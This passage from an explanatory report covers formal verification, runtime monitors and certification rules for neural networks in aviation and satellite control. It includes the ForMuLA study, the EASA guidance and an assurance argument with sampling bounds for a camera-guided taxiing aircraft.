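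A violation means that the barrier function fails somewhere in the region the monitor computed. That region is larger than the set of states the satellite can reach, so the satellite may not have been about to leave the permitted zone. The number of violations also depends on how far ahead the monitor looks. For the largest network, the number of runs with a violation rose from 5 at 40 steps to 181 at 200 steps. Looking further ahead gives the fallback more time but interrupts more runs that might have ended safely.

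The guarantee requires every check to finish within one control interval. Henzinger and colleagues report average check times, all below 16 milliseconds, but no worst-case time. They warn that checks take longer when the satellite is near the boundary, where a late answer is most dangerous, and that the fallback may not react in time. The experiment used one simplified model of orbital motion and a state of six numbers. A controller that works from camera images would also need a model of what the camera will see next.

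### What the ForMuLA study proved

Aviation engineers have begun to try formal methods, a general term for proof techniques such as neural network verification. In ForMuLA (2023), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace studied a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error has no immediate effect on a flight.

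The output is a number rather than a label, so its stability needs a different definition. In *Robustness Verification*, Ducoffe (2024) defines the output as stable if it stays between a lower and an upper limit for every input close to the reference, for example within 5%. Another property in ForMuLA was monotonicity. For instance, a bearing's estimated remaining life should not increase if its measurements show faster wear.

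These properties should hold for every possible input. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) checked them only in a neighborhood around each test point, using bounds to find proofs and simulation to search for counterexamples. They left for future work the question of how much can be inferred from these neighborhoods about the inputs between them.

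According to Cofer, the study used formal verification for stability, robustness and monotonicity, and statistical methods for data quality. Neither this outline nor EASA's summary lists a proof that the network generalizes, meaning that it performs well on inputs that were not in the training data. EASA's follow-up project, MLEAP, investigated generalization, robustness and whether the data represent real operation. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, by Clavière at Collins, later presented a way to bound generalization error by proof instead of sampling.

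EASA concluded that formal methods can support several of its certification objectives but that the tools need to scale better, especially to networks with many inputs. Cofer likewise considers vision networks the hardest to verify.

### What rules and standards require

Aviation authorities assign equipment an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D for minor effects and E for none. EASA's current guidance on machine learning is a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, it requires applicants to document their data, test the network on independent data, give quantified bounds on generalization, and show that the network behaves the same after its transfer to the aircraft's computer. EASA will at first accept only networks trained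 on labeled examples before use, and none in equipment at level A or B.

Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA is exploring formal methods and runtime monitors as acceptable means of compliance, which are ways an applicant may show that it has met an objective. An applicant can therefore propose a proof, but the guidance does not require one, and the applicant can also meet the objectives with other evidence.

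EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and a second one, with requirements for specific areas of aviation, was due in 2026 (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). In September 2026, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was moving toward these requirements.

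SAE and EUROCAE, two standards organizations, are writing ARP6983/ED-324, an industry standard for developing machine learning systems for aviation. In the second half of 2025 it was still a draft covering only levels C and D, with a first release planned for mid-2026. An outline that Cofer presented in 2023 requires developers to show generalization, stability and robustness but doesn't specify how. For simple networks at the higher levels, Cofer suggests formal methods, conventional mathematics or extremely dense test data.

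Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions backup plans as a way to achieve robustness and, where appropriate, requires measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes. It doesn't mention formal methods. Article 15 affects certified aircraft equipment only indirectly, through rules such as EASA's proposal, which responds to the part of the Act that includes Article 15. In May 2026, the EU also removed machinery from direct coverage by the Act's high-risk rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, note that the European Commission has until August 2028 to move the safeguards into machinery law. They give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a person and doesn't brake.

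| Document | Status | Role of formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance since 2024; EASA is preparing rules | Possible means of compliance, not required |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft in late 2025, release planned for mid-2026 | One possible method in the 2023 outline, not required |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary standard, published in 2023 | Its subject: how to use them to assess robustness |
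| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law | Not mentioned |

The US Federal Aviation Administration starts from individual applications instead of general rules. It has agreed with Collins on how to certify, at level D, a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the main evidence is a description of the network and its operating conditions, documentation of the training data, and test results.

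### An assurance argument for a taxiing aircraft

Asaadi, Denney and Pai studied an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway (*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, 2020). Its network has more than two million parameters and, like TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its heading. Professional pilots set the limit for good performance at 2 meters from the centerline. Suppose engineers add a monitor that stops the aircraft after an alarm, and want to argue that the aircraft stays within 2 meters of the centerline on dry runways in daylight. Their argument could use the following claims.

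| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. If every estimate is within 0.5 meters and 3 degrees of the truth, the controller keeps the aircraft within the limit | Proof |
| 2. On nearly all runs without an alarm, every estimate is that accurate | Sampling bound |
| 3. The network never reports "far left" when the aircraft is far right | Proof that depends on a monitor, plus a sampling bound for the detector |
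| 4. The monitor rejects images from other conditions, such as rain or darkness | Monitor, with detection rates measured on such images |
| 5. Nobody can cause a larger error by altering the markings or the image | Failed search with an adaptive attack |
| 6. After an alarm, the aircraft stops within the limit | Sampling bound from test stops |
| 7. The onboard program gives the same estimates as the tested network | Tests on the aircraft's computer, with a margin for rounding |

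Claim 1 is the best candidate for a complete proof because it leaves out the camera. The verifier needs only a few numbers, such as position, heading and speed, and can allow any error within the limits. The proof still depends on a correct model of how the aircraft moves.

Claim 2 connects that proof to real images. Engineers should count whole runs, not single images, as independent samples. If 3,000 runs produce no larger error that the monitor fails to detect, the zero-failure bound puts the failure rate below 0.1% per run at 95% confidence. The tests must use the real controller, since its steering determines which images the camera records.

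Claim 3 does not lower that number, but it rules out one especially dangerous kind of error for every image that the monitor accepts and the detector classifies correctly, including images from runs unlike the tests.

For claim 6, suppose 300 independent test stops all succeed, which bounds the failure rate of stops at 1%. If 5% of runs include an alarm, failed stops add at most 0.05% to the overall failure rate. Adding the bound from claim 2 brings the total to 0.15%, or about one run in 670. The confidence falls to 90% because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong.

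This figure covers only dry runways in daylight and assumes that claims 1 and 7 hold. The calculation uses no number from claims 4 and 5, because neither detection rates on chosen images nor a failed search bounds the failure rate in use.

Asaadi and colleagues instead estimate the probability that the aircraft stays within 2 meters continuously during a run. Their statistical model combines the network's estimates with the aircraft's recent positions, and gives an image less weight if a monitor flags it as unusual. The resulting probability could help determine when the aircraft should slow down. But they fitted the model to simulated runs, so the estimate can't replace the sampling bound in claim 2.

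Engineers could use this evidence to justify trials in which a person watches the aircraft and can brake. A possible failure rate of one in 670 runs would be far too high for taxiing without supervision, and most of that figure comes from claim 2. A stronger proof of claim 1 would not reduce it, but ten times as many successful runs would lower the bound for claim 2 to 0.01%.
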